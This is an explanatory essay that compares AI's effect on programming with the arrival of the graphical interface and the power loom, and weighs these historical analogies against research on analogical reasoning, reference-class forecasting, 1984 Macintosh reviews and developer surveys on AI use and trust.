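# Comparing AI's effect on programming with the graphical interface and the Industrial Revolution

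## What is being compared, and what each comparison predicts

People who forecast what AI will do to programming often compare it with one of two earlier technologies. One is the graphical interface, which changed how people operate computers in the 1980s and 1990s. The other is the machinery that took over textile work in the Industrial Revolution, the move from hand production to powered factories that began in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Each forecast is an analogy that takes part of the outcome of a past event, the source case, and applies it to an event still under way, the target case. Here the target case is always AI's effect on software work. The outcome carried over may be that the doubters were wrong, that the experts kept their jobs, that the craftsmen lost theirs, or that later generations were better off.

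### What programmers do, and what a coding agent does

Typing code is only part of a programmer's job. Somebody has to find out what the users need and write it down precisely enough to build from. Programmers then design the parts of the system, write the code, review each other's changes, test the result, put it into operation and repair it when it breaks. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) sort this work into three layers: deciding, executing and delivering. They cite a 2019 review of earlier studies, which put coding at 9% to 61% of developers' time. If AI did all the coding instantly and changed nothing else, a developer at the low end would finish the whole job about 1.1 times as fast, and one at the high end about 2.6 times as fast.

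But AI also affects other parts of programming. GitHub Copilot, the first AI coding tool most programmers encountered, appeared in 2021 and suggested the next lines as the programmer typed. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. According to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), an agent usually reads the project's files, plans a change across several of them, runs commands and tests, looks at what failed, revises, and delivers the finished change. Copilot now has an agent too. Windows Latest's *Microsoft distinguished engineer says typing code is absolutely over* (2026) reports that it can take a task, work in the background and open a pull request, which is a proposed change that waits for review.

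The testing organisation METR rates agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured in the hours a human expert would need (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). As of December 2026, the strongest agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Agents have done less well when the goal is vague. In *Clearing the Fog of War*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) used an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to build a small game-hacking program for teaching. They found the agent good at well-defined pieces of work but "much less reliable on open-ended goals", though stronger models have come out since.

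### The command line, the graphical interface and the loom

A command line lets people use a computer by typing commands in a fixed syntax. Early personal computers showed a black screen and a blinking cursor, with nothing to suggest what to type. To make a folder, a user had to know the command "mkdir". The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *The Text Box Isn't Enough*, calls such commands "incantations" that separated technical users from everyone else. Those who learned the commands could also string them together, save the string in a file and run it again, which is a simple kind of programming.

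A graphical interface (GUI) shows the possible actions on screen through windows, icons and menus, so users can point at what they want instead of remembering commands. Apple's Macintosh brought the idea to a wide public in 1984, to mixed reviews from experienced users, and Microsoft Windows later brought it to most offices. Programmers still wrote the software behind the icons by typing code. Windows changed their work through its built-in drivers, the low-level code that operates printers, modems and disks, rather than through its graphical interface. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly recalls in *The End of Programming as We Know It* that every computer maker once needed engineers to write drivers. Once Windows included them, most programmers no longer had to think about them.

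Cloth-making has two main stages, spinning fibre into yarn and weaving yarn into cloth. Spinning machines came first, and the cheap yarn made plenty of work for handloom weavers, who usually worked at home and were paid by the piece. The power loom, a factory machine, then displaced them in Britain, mainly after 1820, and their earnings collapsed. Displacement here means the loss of demand for workers when a machine takes over tasks they did.

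The GUI changed how people use a product, while the loom changed how people make one. A coding agent does some of both, so neither comparison fully covers it. A programmer can use it to produce code faster, and a shopkeeper can use it to get a working program without hiring a programmer.

### Four arguments

| | Premise about the past | Premise about AI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Experienced users dismissed the GUI, and it won | Experienced programmers dismiss AI tools | AI tools will win, and the sceptics are wrong |
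| (b) | The GUI brought in millions of new users, and expert work went on | AI lets many more people make software | Programmers will still have work, perhaps more of it |
| (c) | The power loom made cheap cloth without the weaver's skill, and weavers lost their living | AI makes cheap software without the programmer's skill | Programmers will lose pay, standing or jobs |
| (d) | Industrialisation hurt some workers and later made nearly everyone richer | AI will raise output in the same way | The losses will pass |

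Jakob Nielsen (2025), in *UX Roundup*, makes argument (a) from personal experience. Nielsen is a usability researcher who sold courses on graphical interface design to corporate computing departments in the late 1980s. He recalls that big companies ignored the "toy" Macintosh until Microsoft and IBM took up the graphical interface, after which even the most conservative department had to change within a year. His criticism is aimed at companies and interface designers. He thinks many designers are in the same kind of denial about AI, and guesses that the rush to adopt it will come in 2027. Vivek Haldar, in *AI resistance considered harmful (for programmers)*, criticizes programmers, especially those who make videos mocking the buggy code that AI produces. He calls them the latest in a line of "techno-primitivists", but his historical examples are compilers (which translate readable code into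 machine instructions) and editors that complete code automatically, not the graphical interface. The popular form of (a) combines Nielsen's history of the graphical interface with Haldar's criticism of programmers.

The same history can also support a different comparison. Tunguz likens the AI chat box, with its empty field and blinking cursor, to the command line. In this comparison, people who think a text box is enough for AI correspond to the critics of the 1980s who thought typed commands were all anyone needed, and he forecasts that graphical interfaces will be built on top of the text box. Nielsen has since grouped the interfaces differently as well. In the February 2026 *UX Roundup*, Nielsen (2026) put the command line and the GUI in a single sixty-year era of giving computers commands, and treated AI, to which people state what they want, as the first new kind of interface since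 that era began. On that view, the arrival of the GUI was a smaller change than the shift to AI that it is used to explain.

Argument (a) is also much less useful as a forecast now, because a good part of it has come true. In the same newsletter, Nielsen named three celebrated programmers who had started using AI for at least some of their coding, including Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. That month, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* that software engineers at major technology companies said they had stopped writing code.

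Steven Sinofsky, who used to run the Windows division at Microsoft, gives a version of (b) in *Death of Software. Nah* (2026). The essay appeared on the site of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in software companies. He points out that the GUI spread enormously while the command line survived underneath it, in cloud computing and in phones. He concludes, "We need vastly more software, not less." That may well be right, but it isn't a forecast about programmers, because Sinofsky also expects AI to change who builds the software.

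O'Reilly argues that when software became easier to make, its price fell and people bought so much more of it that the number of programmers grew. In his example, AI makes each programmer ten times as productive while the opportunities for useful programming grow twentyfold, so the world needs twice as many programmers. In general, if output per programmer rises by a factor *p* and the amount of software people want rises by a factor *q*, the number of programmers is multiplied by *q*/*p*. If demand rose only fivefold in his example, the number would halve. O'Reilly assumes the twentyfold figure. Evidence from the years of Windows and the web can show that demand rose by more than productivity then, but it can't establish how much demand will rise with AI.

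Others reach the same forecast from different, arguably better source cases. The programmer D. Richard Hipp, whom Willison (2026) quotes, recalls the arrival of SQL, which replaced long COBOL programs with short requests for data. "It just meant the job changed a little bit," he says. *The Future of Development Environments with AI Foundation Models* (2025) says much the same of compilers: they saved a great deal of effort, and teams took on larger problems instead of shrinking. The GUI is weaker support for (b) because it mostly changed what everyone else did with software, whereas compilers and SQL changed how programmers produce it.

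The premise that the GUI left expert work intact has at least one exception. Desktop publishing, which let people lay out pages on a graphical screen, automated most of the work of compositors, the skilled workers who set type. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) offers this as a reassuring parallel for programmers, because the need for typography and design survived. That need did survive, but compositors who could not become designers lost their trade.

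Argument (c) has an unusually blunt statement from the economist Noah Smith. His blog Noahpinion, in *The Fall of the Nerds*, describes software engineers as "the master weavers, the master potters, the artisan blacksmiths of the modern age". The power loom let an unskilled worker make cloth almost as good as a master's for far less money, and Smith thinks AI coding tools are doing the same for software. What he forecasts is narrower than the comparison suggests. He expects people who understand software to stay around, fixing problems and maintaining systems, in work that is "much less of a craft". The loss he is sure of is in the value of skills that people spent whole careers building up. Conffab's *The rise of industrial software* (2026) asks a harsher question, whether programmers will follow the weavers into "essentially non-existence in a decade or so". (The weavers' decline took several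 decades.)

Some writers who compare AI with the Industrial Revolution also say where they think the comparison fails. Chris Loy (2025), in *The rise of industrial software*, calls large language models "a steam engine moment for software" and expects a flood of cheap, disposable programs. But he doubts that human-written software will shrink to a niche, like tailored suits, because garment factories make copies of existing goods, while software advances by solving new problems and reusing the solutions. Marek Obitko adds that weaving consisted of repeatable motions that a machine could take over directly, while much of programming is deciding what the code should do. He also thinks developers have more room to change their work than weavers had. These are reasons to doubt that AI will quickly and completely replace programmers, but they don't apply to those whose main skill is turning someone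 else's specification into code. Obitko lists routine, well-specified work as the most exposed.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is optimistic about (d) in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), though he has an obvious interest in the answer. He concedes that "whole classes of jobs" will go, but expects people to find new things to do, citing "job change after the industrial revolution" as evidence. Hou and colleagues, who teach computing, apply the idea to programmers and call the shock to the job market "temporary". They support this by saying that "the power loom displaced many weavers, yet the textile industry expanded dramatically". Both claims are true, but the industry's growth does not make the loss temporary for the displaced weavers. Masoud Makrehchi is more careful in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), writing that "long-run growth is likely, but short-run shocks are inevitable."

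O'Reilly, though an optimist, cites the economist James Bessen, who studied the early textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts. According to Bessen, wages stayed flat or depressed for most of the first fifty years of the Industrial Revolution, partly because owners kept the gains and partly because workers and firms needed decades to learn how to use the machines well. If AI brought a similar delay, the short run would last until a programmer who is thirty now was eighty. In *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) is fairly hopeful about software. Textile employment grew for over a century because people bought more cloth as it got cheaper, and it stopped growing only when they had about as much as they wanted. He thinks software is not near that point, but he would change his mind if demand for new software dried up or if software could be produced without human labour.

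### Whether a tool wins, and what happens to the people who use it

Argument (a) is about adoption, while the other three are about jobs and pay. People often move between the two subjects within a paragraph. Haldar begins with programmers who refuse to use AI and ends by warning that beginners who listen to them will damage "their learning, growth, and ultimately, their careers". O'Reilly quotes the programmer Steve Yegge making a similar prediction, that AI will replace developers who cling to old tools and that those who master the new ones will be in demand.

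That might be true, but the success of a tool doesn't establish it. The number of programmers grew after the GUI succeeded, whereas the power loom's success cost handloom weavers their trade, even if they had foreseen it in 1815. Someone who fully accepts (a) can therefore believe either (b) or (c). People who expect heavy losses also infer too much from a tool's success. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize executives who announce layoffs alongside the share of their code that AI now writes, as though that share explained the layoffs. They call the figure "almost completely disconnected from what matters for labor displacement", since somebody still has to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.

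The three arguments about work conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different groups of people. Argument (b) is about the size of an occupation, (c) is about the people who hold a particular skill today, and (d) is about a whole society over generations. All three patterns occurred in cotton, where the industry took on more workers, the handloom weavers were ruined, and later generations bought cheap cloth. Altman and Smith could both be right about programming. A rise in the number of employed developers would be good evidence for (b), but only weak evidence against (c) if the new jobs went to people with different skills. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that overall demand will hold up, but they still expect a rocky time for many individual engineers.

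## When a historical parallel counts as evidence

All four arguments about programming go from known resemblances to one that nobody has yet observed. Thomas Reid reasoned this way in 1785 when he suggested that other planets might have inhabitants. His grounds were that, like the Earth, they all orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) cites Reid's argument as an example of very weak support. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because nobody knew which other properties of a planet might matter to life.

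### Similarities and causes

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed laying out such arguments in a table, with a column for each case. Similarities run across the table, and she called them horizontal relations. Vertical relations run down a column and connect the features of one case with each other, as a cause connects with its effect. Hesse held that an analogy is acceptable only if the vertical relations in the source case are causal, and only if nobody has a compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target case. Argument (a), that experts dismissed the GUI and it won, looks like this in her layout:

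| | Graphical interface | AI coding tools |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Experienced users dismissed it | Experienced programmers dismissed them |
| Known similarity | Big companies thought it was a toy | Critics mocked the buggy code |
| Outcome | It won | They will win (inferred) |

The rows match well from left to right. But nothing in the left-hand column explains how the first two rows led to the third.

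In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner argues that people understand an analogy by carrying over relations between things and leaving behind most of the things' own features. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system concludes that the electron revolves around the nucleus as a planet revolves around the sun, but not that the nucleus is yellow. They also carry over the sun's greater mass relative to the planets, but not its greater heat. Mass belongs to a connected system with attraction, distance and motion, in which a change to one part changes the others, but heat is not part of that system. Gentner calls this preference for connected systems the systematicity principle.

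Gentner calls a comparison a "mere appearance match" when two things share features but no relations, and such a match explains very little. She also suspected that the resemblances people notice most easily are often poor guides to causes, because when two things have almost everything in common, it is hard to tell which part matters. The AI chat box looks very like a command line. This resemblance may be why Tunguz's comparison comes to mind so easily, and it is a reason to be careful with the comparison.

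A well-connected analogy can still be a bad argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was, because ancient Mars was warmer. But cold hinders life, so life is more likely to have existed on ancient Mars, and the extra similarity in temperature makes the argument worse. This doesn't really conflict with Gentner's theory, since she treated whether to accept an analogy's conclusion as a separate question.

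Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, proposes two conditions for accepting an analogy. The source case must contain a clear connection between the known similarities and the outcome (the "prior association"), and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case, with no critical difference that would prevent it. This is looser than Hesse's rule because the connection need not be a known cause. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and predicted that it would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal. He knew of no cause that tied the twelve to the thirteenth, but the many similarities made it a reasonable guess, and he asked for an experiment. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal schema for analogies exists, so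 applying his conditions still requires looking at the facts of each case.

### Dismissal did not make the graphical interface succeed

As a causal argument, (a) fails Bartha's first condition. The GUI spread because people could use a computer without memorising commands and, according to Nielsen, because Microsoft and IBM adopted it. If experienced users had welcomed the Macintosh in 1984, it would have been just as easy for beginners and would probably have succeeded sooner. The experts' dismissal, like the cold in Antarctica, made the outcome harder to reach.

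A better argument is that AI will spread for the same reason the GUI did. The GUI opened computers to people who would never have learned the commands, and AI opens software-making to people who would never have learned to code. Because this argument is based on a cause, the discussion can move on to critical differences between the two cases. One may be how soon people notice mistakes. Someone who picks the wrong menu item usually sees the result at once, whereas a shopkeeper with an AI-written accounting program may not find out for a year that it gets the tax wrong. The argument also doesn't depend on what sceptics said, so it gives no reason to ignore an experienced programmer who points out a particular fault in the tools.

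The arguments about work meet the first condition better. Argument (c) gives a cause, the machine that made the weaver's skill unnecessary, but it must be stated more exactly to explain why spinning machines had not hurt the same weavers. Loy and Obitko raise the right kind of objection to the comparison because they propose critical differences. Argument (b) also gives a cause, the fall in price, and the dispute is about the size of its effect.

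### The tools nobody remembers

A defender of (a) could retreat to a statistical claim, as Franklin did. Perhaps dismissal doesn't cause success, but the tools that experts dismiss tend to succeed anyway. Checking this would require counting all the dismissed tools, including those that failed. Memory is a poor source for that count because people still tell the story of the Macintosh and its critics, but hardly anyone tells the story of a product that experts dismissed in 1984 and that then disappeared. Programming also has forgotten tools of this kind.

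In a hypothetical example, 1,000 new tools appear and 10% of them succeed. Experts dismiss 80% of the tools that will succeed and 70% of those that will fail.

| | Succeed | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismiss | 80 | 630 | 710 |
| Experts welcome | 20 | 270 | 290 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 710 dismissed tools, 80 succeed, or about 11%. The chance of success was 10% before anyone knew the experts' opinion, so their dismissal is almost no evidence of whether a tool will succeed, even though they were wrong about four-fifths of the successes. Now suppose people later remember 90% of the dismissed successes but only 2% of the dismissed failures. They remember 72 successes and about 13 failures, so 85% of the dismissed tools they remember succeeded.

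What matters is the ratio between the two rates of dismissal, which in this example is 80 to 70, or about 1.14. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by that ratio. With starting odds of 1 to 9, other ratios give these results:

| Successes dismissed | Failures dismissed | Ratio | Chance of success after dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
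| 40% | 70% | 0.57 | 6% |
| 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 11% |
| 80% | 36% | 2.2 | 20% |
| 80% | 9% | 8.9 | 50% |

Dismissal would raise a tool's chance of success to one half only if the experts rejected most of the good tools and accepted nine-tenths of the bad ones. It's hard to believe that such experts exist. The top row seems more realistic. Experts with even a little skill dismiss failures more often than successes, so a dismissal counts slightly against a tool.

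Sceptics make the same mistake when they say that AI's promoters sound like the promoters of some earlier product that failed. The resemblance is probably real, but promoters of successful products sounded like that too. A 10% starting chance is also years out of date for AI coding tools, which have already spread widely.

### Which past cases to count

In practice, people estimate a figure like the 10% in the example from a reference class, the set of past cases whose outcomes they count. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Their best-known illustration comes from Kahneman's work on a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Team members predicted that they would need between 18 and 30 months to prepare a proposal. Kahneman then asked the most experienced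 member about similar projects, and he said that about 40% of those teams had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team's own project took eight years.

Some evidence suggests that counting many cases works better than relying on a few. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investors and found that a reference class of past deals served them better than a few deals they already knew well. In a second study, of film revenues, forecasts that weighted past films by similarity were more accurate than those from regression, the usual statistical method.

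It is much less obvious what to count with AI than it was with the curriculum. A coding agent could be classed with new tools for programmers, with machines that took over skilled work, or with attempts to automate programming, many of which failed. Each class would give a different estimate. Makrehchi puts AI in three classes. Nuclear technology suggests a small chance of catastrophe, the Industrial Revolution suggests growth with painful shocks, and computing from the PC to the smartphone suggests steady spread to ordinary users. Makrehchi thinks all three fit, which may be true, but that leaves a forecaster with no single rate to start from.

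Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and most have treated it as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of it also affect the other main interpretations, including probability as a degree of belief. So a forecaster can't avoid it by calling the number just a personal estimate.

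A class can also be plainly wrong. *The Outside View's Domain*, a forum post, parodies the method with Plato's argument that life must come from death, as death comes from life, because waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking. When the other speaker objects that these are different things, Plato accuses him of pointing out differences to avoid the obvious generalisation. The objection is right, since whatever wakes a sleeper doesn't act on the dead. Bartha's conditions help here too, because they favour a class whose members share a cause that could also operate in the new case. They narrow the choice of class for programming but don't settle it, since more than one cause operates there.

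### Tests of forecasting by analogy

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether using analogies methodically helps people forecast better. They suspected that people usually stop looking once they find a parallel that supports what they already expect. One of their examples is an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, which the US Environmental Protection Agency approved after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Britain. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

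For the test, Green and Armstrong described eight real conflicts, among them a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between neighbouring countries over a dam. They disguised them where experts might otherwise have recognised them, and offered between three and six possible outcomes for each. Some experts simply chose the outcome they expected. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, noted the similarities and differences, scored each one for similarity from 0 to 10, and marked which of the possible outcomes it pointed to. The researchers then took the outcome of the highest-scoring analogy as the forecast, whatever the expert personally expected. Green and Armstrong (2004), the working paper with the same title, has the fuller results:

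| | Correct forecasts | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 28% | |
| Experts without the method | 32% | 106 |
| Experts with structured analogies | 46% | 97 |
| of these, with one analogy | 38% | 53 |
| of these, with two or more | 56% | 44 |
| with two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

The method did better in seven of the eight conflicts. General seniority didn't help, and experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest. Overruling the analogies didn't help either. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the outcomes of the analogies they had listed. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45%.

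These results are encouraging, but the study was small, and the 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the methods at random, and experts who can recall two similar conflicts may simply understand conflicts better. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* later gave 60% as the accuracy of structured analogies in general, but the figure for the whole group was 46%.

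The 32% figure for unaided experts also bears on argument (a). If experts judge new tools about as badly as these experts judged conflicts, their dismissal of a tool gives sceptics and optimists almost no evidence about whether it will succeed.

Later tests found smaller benefits. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts about two government programmes, a laptop subsidy for students and internet-safety training for parents. They used a simpler version of the method, in which the experts made the final forecasts themselves. It cut the average error by only 8.4% compared with unaided judgment, and did worse on two of the five questions. A group of five experts who talked through their analogies over dinner cut the error by 54.4%, but the size of that gain means little because it comes from a single group,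 all with high expertise, answering five questions. Still, the simpler version wasn't a fair test of what Green and Armstrong had recommended, because it left out the mechanical rule and the experts working alone recalled only about one analogy each.

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, had much more data. They forecast the yearly sales of 21 products launched after 1995, such as digital cameras and smartphones, from the sales histories of 23 earlier ones. A forecast from a single earlier product, picked at random, was off by 69% of the new product's average yearly sales. Using the most similar product, judged on 13 characteristics, reduced the error only to 65%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Averaging the five most similar products reduced it to 53%, and so did averaging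 all 23. When they averaged products picked at random, most of the improvement came from the first five or six.

Choosing the best match carefully helped very little, while adding more cases helped a good deal. All the cases were consumer electronics, however, so even the random choices came from a sensible class. The result is a problem for arguments that the GUI, or the loom, is the one true parallel for AI. For programming, it would mean looking at compilers, SQL and desktop publishing alongside the two famous cases, and including some tools that failed.

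Goodwin and colleagues also found that older products had become a worse guide to newer ones. Existing buyers drew in new buyers much faster for the later products, perhaps because of the internet or because prices fell more quickly. Nobody could have predicted that change from the data up to 1995. Averaging more old cases doesn't correct this kind of error, because all the old cases share it. Forecasts of how long AI will take to spread, or how long workers will have to adjust, run the same risk when their timing is based on the GUI or the cotton mills.

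### When there is no better model

Sometimes we have only an analogy to go on. Archaeologists found odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots in Peru and had no written record to explain them. Potters in Peru today use such marks to identify their own pots when they share a kiln, so the ancient marks probably showed ownership too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there may be no other way to reach a conclusion in such cases, though some archaeologists dispute this.

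Decision theory has a similar idea. Under the standard theory, expected utility, people list the possible states of the world, give each a probability, and choose the action with the best average result. They can't do this if they don't know what the possible states are. For this situation, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed case-based decision theory, in which people judge an action by how it turned out in similar cases. As *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018) explains, they meant it to complement expected utility and be used only when the possible states are unknown.

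An analogy can also show that an idea deserves investigation, which is a more modest use than supplying a probability. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with breeding domestic animals and plants, together with what people knew of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then looked at whether the hypothesis explained many facts.

Researchers can answer much of the question about programming without an analogy, by timing programmers with and without AI and by tracking jobs and wages. It's harder to say how much software people will want in 2040 if it costs almost nothing to make, or what new kinds of work will exist by then. Historical cases are useful for these questions because nobody can list the possible answers, let alone give them probabilities. The cotton case gives researchers a reason to measure whether software purchases keep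 growing as fast as the price falls, but they can't use it to determine whether that will happen.

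## What experienced users said about the graphical interface, and what developers say about AI

People often support argument (a), that experts dismissed the GUI and it won, with a quotation about the Macintosh attributed to the newspaper columnist John C. Dvorak, but part of the quotation isn't in his column.

### The reviews of 1984

Dvorak reviewed the Macintosh in the San Francisco Examiner on 19 February 1984, about four weeks after its launch. In the version people repeat, he calls the mouse an "experimental pointing device", adds that there is "no evidence that people want to use these things", and says he doesn't want one of these "new fangled devices". Elmer-DeWitt (2009), in *Jan. 1984*, gave this version in Fortune for the computer's 25th anniversary, taking it from a collection on an investors' site. He then had to add a correction because some of the words, including "new fangled",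 are not in the Examiner piece. He could not establish whether Dvorak ever wrote them, and Dvorak did not remember using the phrase. Gruber (2009) still reprinted the whole passage that October on a blog about Apple, as an old prediction that had proved wrong.

Dvorak seems to have disliked the mouse. In *Mouse vs. Magic Trackpad*, Elmer-DeWitt (2010) still attributed the sentence about evidence to him, so it is probably genuine. In Coding Horror's *John Dvorak Blogging OG*, a former computer salesman who kept the column says it compared the mouse to a "joystick". But without the doubtful ending, the remark is about demand, and it was fair in February 1984, when few people had ever used a mouse. Apple's earlier computer with one, the Lisa, had been too expensive for much of the market, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *The World According to Macintosh (in 1994)* (2024).

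Other reviewers mostly liked the interface. The table combines the reviews that Elmer-DeWitt collected with those in Smithsonian Magazine's *What Reviewers Said About the First Mac When It Debuted*.

| Reviewer | Praise | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Erik Sandberg-Diment, New York Times | Far sharper graphics than any rival, and much easier to use | Nine-inch black-and-white screen, no number pad |
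| Larry Magid, Los Angeles Times | The mouse is intuitive | |
| Gregg Williams, Byte | A step towards the computer as an appliance | |
| Thomas Neudecker, InfoWorld | The one machine that could challenge IBM | |
| John Anderson, Creative Computing | Promises ease of use without loss of power | Eleven faults, starting with too little memory |
| Jonathan and Andrew Seybold, The Seybold Report | | Under-equipped, with a different operating system from the Lisa |
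| John C. Dvorak, San Francisco Examiner | | No evidence that people want a mouse |

Dvorak is the only one of the seven whose quoted remarks reject the interface. Magid, one of the other six, was the kind of user who is supposed to have resisted it. He was comfortable with a keyboard and thought the mouse sounded "cumbersome" when someone described it to him. He had tried one and changed his mind by the time his review appeared, which Revert to Saved's *On forgetting revolutions in UI* dates to 29 January 1984.

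Most of the complaints were about the early Macintosh itself, and many were correct. Anderson objected that it had a single slow floppy drive, no expansion slots, no colour and no way to run two programs at once. Bill Gates said that anyone who could write a good application in its 128 kilobytes of memory deserved a medal. Microsoft was writing software for the Macintosh and developing Windows at the time, so Gates was not objecting to graphical interfaces in general. The rudest verdict came from the software executive Philippe Kahn in January 1985. David Bunnell of Macworld magazine later called Kahn "half right", because the early Macintosh was underpowered and had no hard drive and very little software.

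One complaint was closer to a criticism of the graphical interface itself. The original review in Creative Computing (1984) pointed out that the keyboard had no function keys or arrow keys, because Apple expected people to use the mouse instead. People who edited text by keyboard all day could no longer work the old way. Apple chose to leave those keys out, which a graphical interface doesn't require, and it put the arrow keys back in 1986.

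Seven reviews can't show how common outright dismissal was among ordinary experienced users, who didn't write for newspapers. Elmer-DeWitt remembers the "anger and derision" with which keyboard users greeted the mouse, and Nielsen remembers corporate departments calling the Macintosh a toy. Both were writing long afterwards, but there's no reason to think they are wrong. Some experienced users did dismiss the graphical interface, though most of the published experts didn't. The claim that all the experts did is based in large part on one altered quotation.

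### Offices switched years later

The critics' complaints also help explain why the graphical interface took so long to reach most offices. In 1984 most desktop computers couldn't display graphics. The Macintosh could, but it cost $2,495, while IBM's rival home machine, the PCjr, cost $1,269 and had a larger screen.

Apple fixed many of the faults within about three years. It quadrupled the memory before the end of 1984 and doubled that in 1986. In 1987 it added expansion slots, colour and a way to keep several programs open at once. A page-layout program and an affordable laser printer had also made desktop publishing possible in 1985, which gave some offices their first good reason to buy a Macintosh.

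Microsoft released the first version of Windows late in 1985, but few people used it. Windows sold in large numbers only from version 3.0, in 1990, when ordinary office PCs had enough memory and good enough screens to run it tolerably. Windows 95 then made the graphical interface the normal way to start using a PC. The general switch therefore came six to eleven years after the Macintosh's release in 1984, depending on whether one dates it to Windows 3.0 or Windows 95. A manager who decided in 1984 to keep the office on typed commands for another five years would have had little reason to regret it.

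Whether the sceptics were wrong therefore depends on the date. Some were wrong to think the idea would never catch on, but those who thought the machine wasn't ready for their office were right for several years. They then had to change quickly, if Nielsen remembers correctly that the last holdouts switched within a year. The enthusiasts made mistakes too. Williams predicted in Byte that other companies would imitate the Macintosh but not copy it, and that Apple's name would become synonymous with the personal computer. Microsoft copied it so thoroughly that "PC" came to mean a computer running Windows.

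### Programmers kept the command line

In 1999, fifteen years after the Macintosh, the novelist Neal Stephenson published a defence of typed commands, *In the Beginning... Was the Command Line*. He argued that windows and icons are metaphors that designers put between people and their computers. They help as long as the user wants something the designer foresaw, but they also hide what the machine is doing. The computer carries out a typed command exactly, even when the result is disastrous, and Stephenson compared this to an industrial drill powerful enough to injure whoever holds it. He didn't expect most people to want such a drill. His argument is about control, so it would hold even if the mouse were faster, which researchers have tested separately.

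Programmers have largely behaved as he would have wished. In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, the most used technologies included JavaScript, Python, and Bash and similar shells, the languages people type at a command line. Programmers also use graphical programs, and most write code in an editor with windows and menus.

Many of the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 also run on the command line. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) puts Claude Code, made by Anthropic, first among agents, with 66% of agent users. It began as a command-line program, and people still commonly run it that way. The command line suits an agent because a language model reads and writes text, and there it doesn't have to find buttons on a screen. The programmer types a request in ordinary English and the agent supplies the commands,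 so the programmer doesn't need to remember them.

This complicates the GUI comparison. Some experts wrongly expected ordinary office workers to go on memorising commands, but experts who expected to keep using commands themselves were right, and they still use them. AI could likewise become popular with shopkeepers while some programmers keep writing important parts of their code by hand, and that wouldn't show that the programmers had misjudged their own work.

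### What developers say about AI

Several organisations now survey thousands of developers every year, so their opinion of AI doesn't have to be reconstructed from seven reviews. One survey comes from DORA, a Google research programme on how software teams perform. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Of these, 90% used AI at work (Google Cloud, 2025), compared with 76% the year before (TechTarget, 2025). Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports the answers on trust. Stack Overflow runs the other large survey. The 2025 figures below come from Stack Overflow (2025), and the share using AI in 2026 comes from Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

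| Survey | Respondents | Use AI | Trust in its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, 2025 | Nearly 5,000 | 90% | 24% trust it a lot or a great deal, 30% a little or not at all |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | About 33,000 on these questions | 79% | 33% trust its accuracy, 46% distrust it |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | 30,903, of whom 14,304 answered on trust | 83% | 48% trust it when they can easily check it, 12% don't trust it for most tasks |

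AI spread among developers much faster than the graphical interface did among offices. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. One likely reason is that developers could use the tools on the computers they already had.

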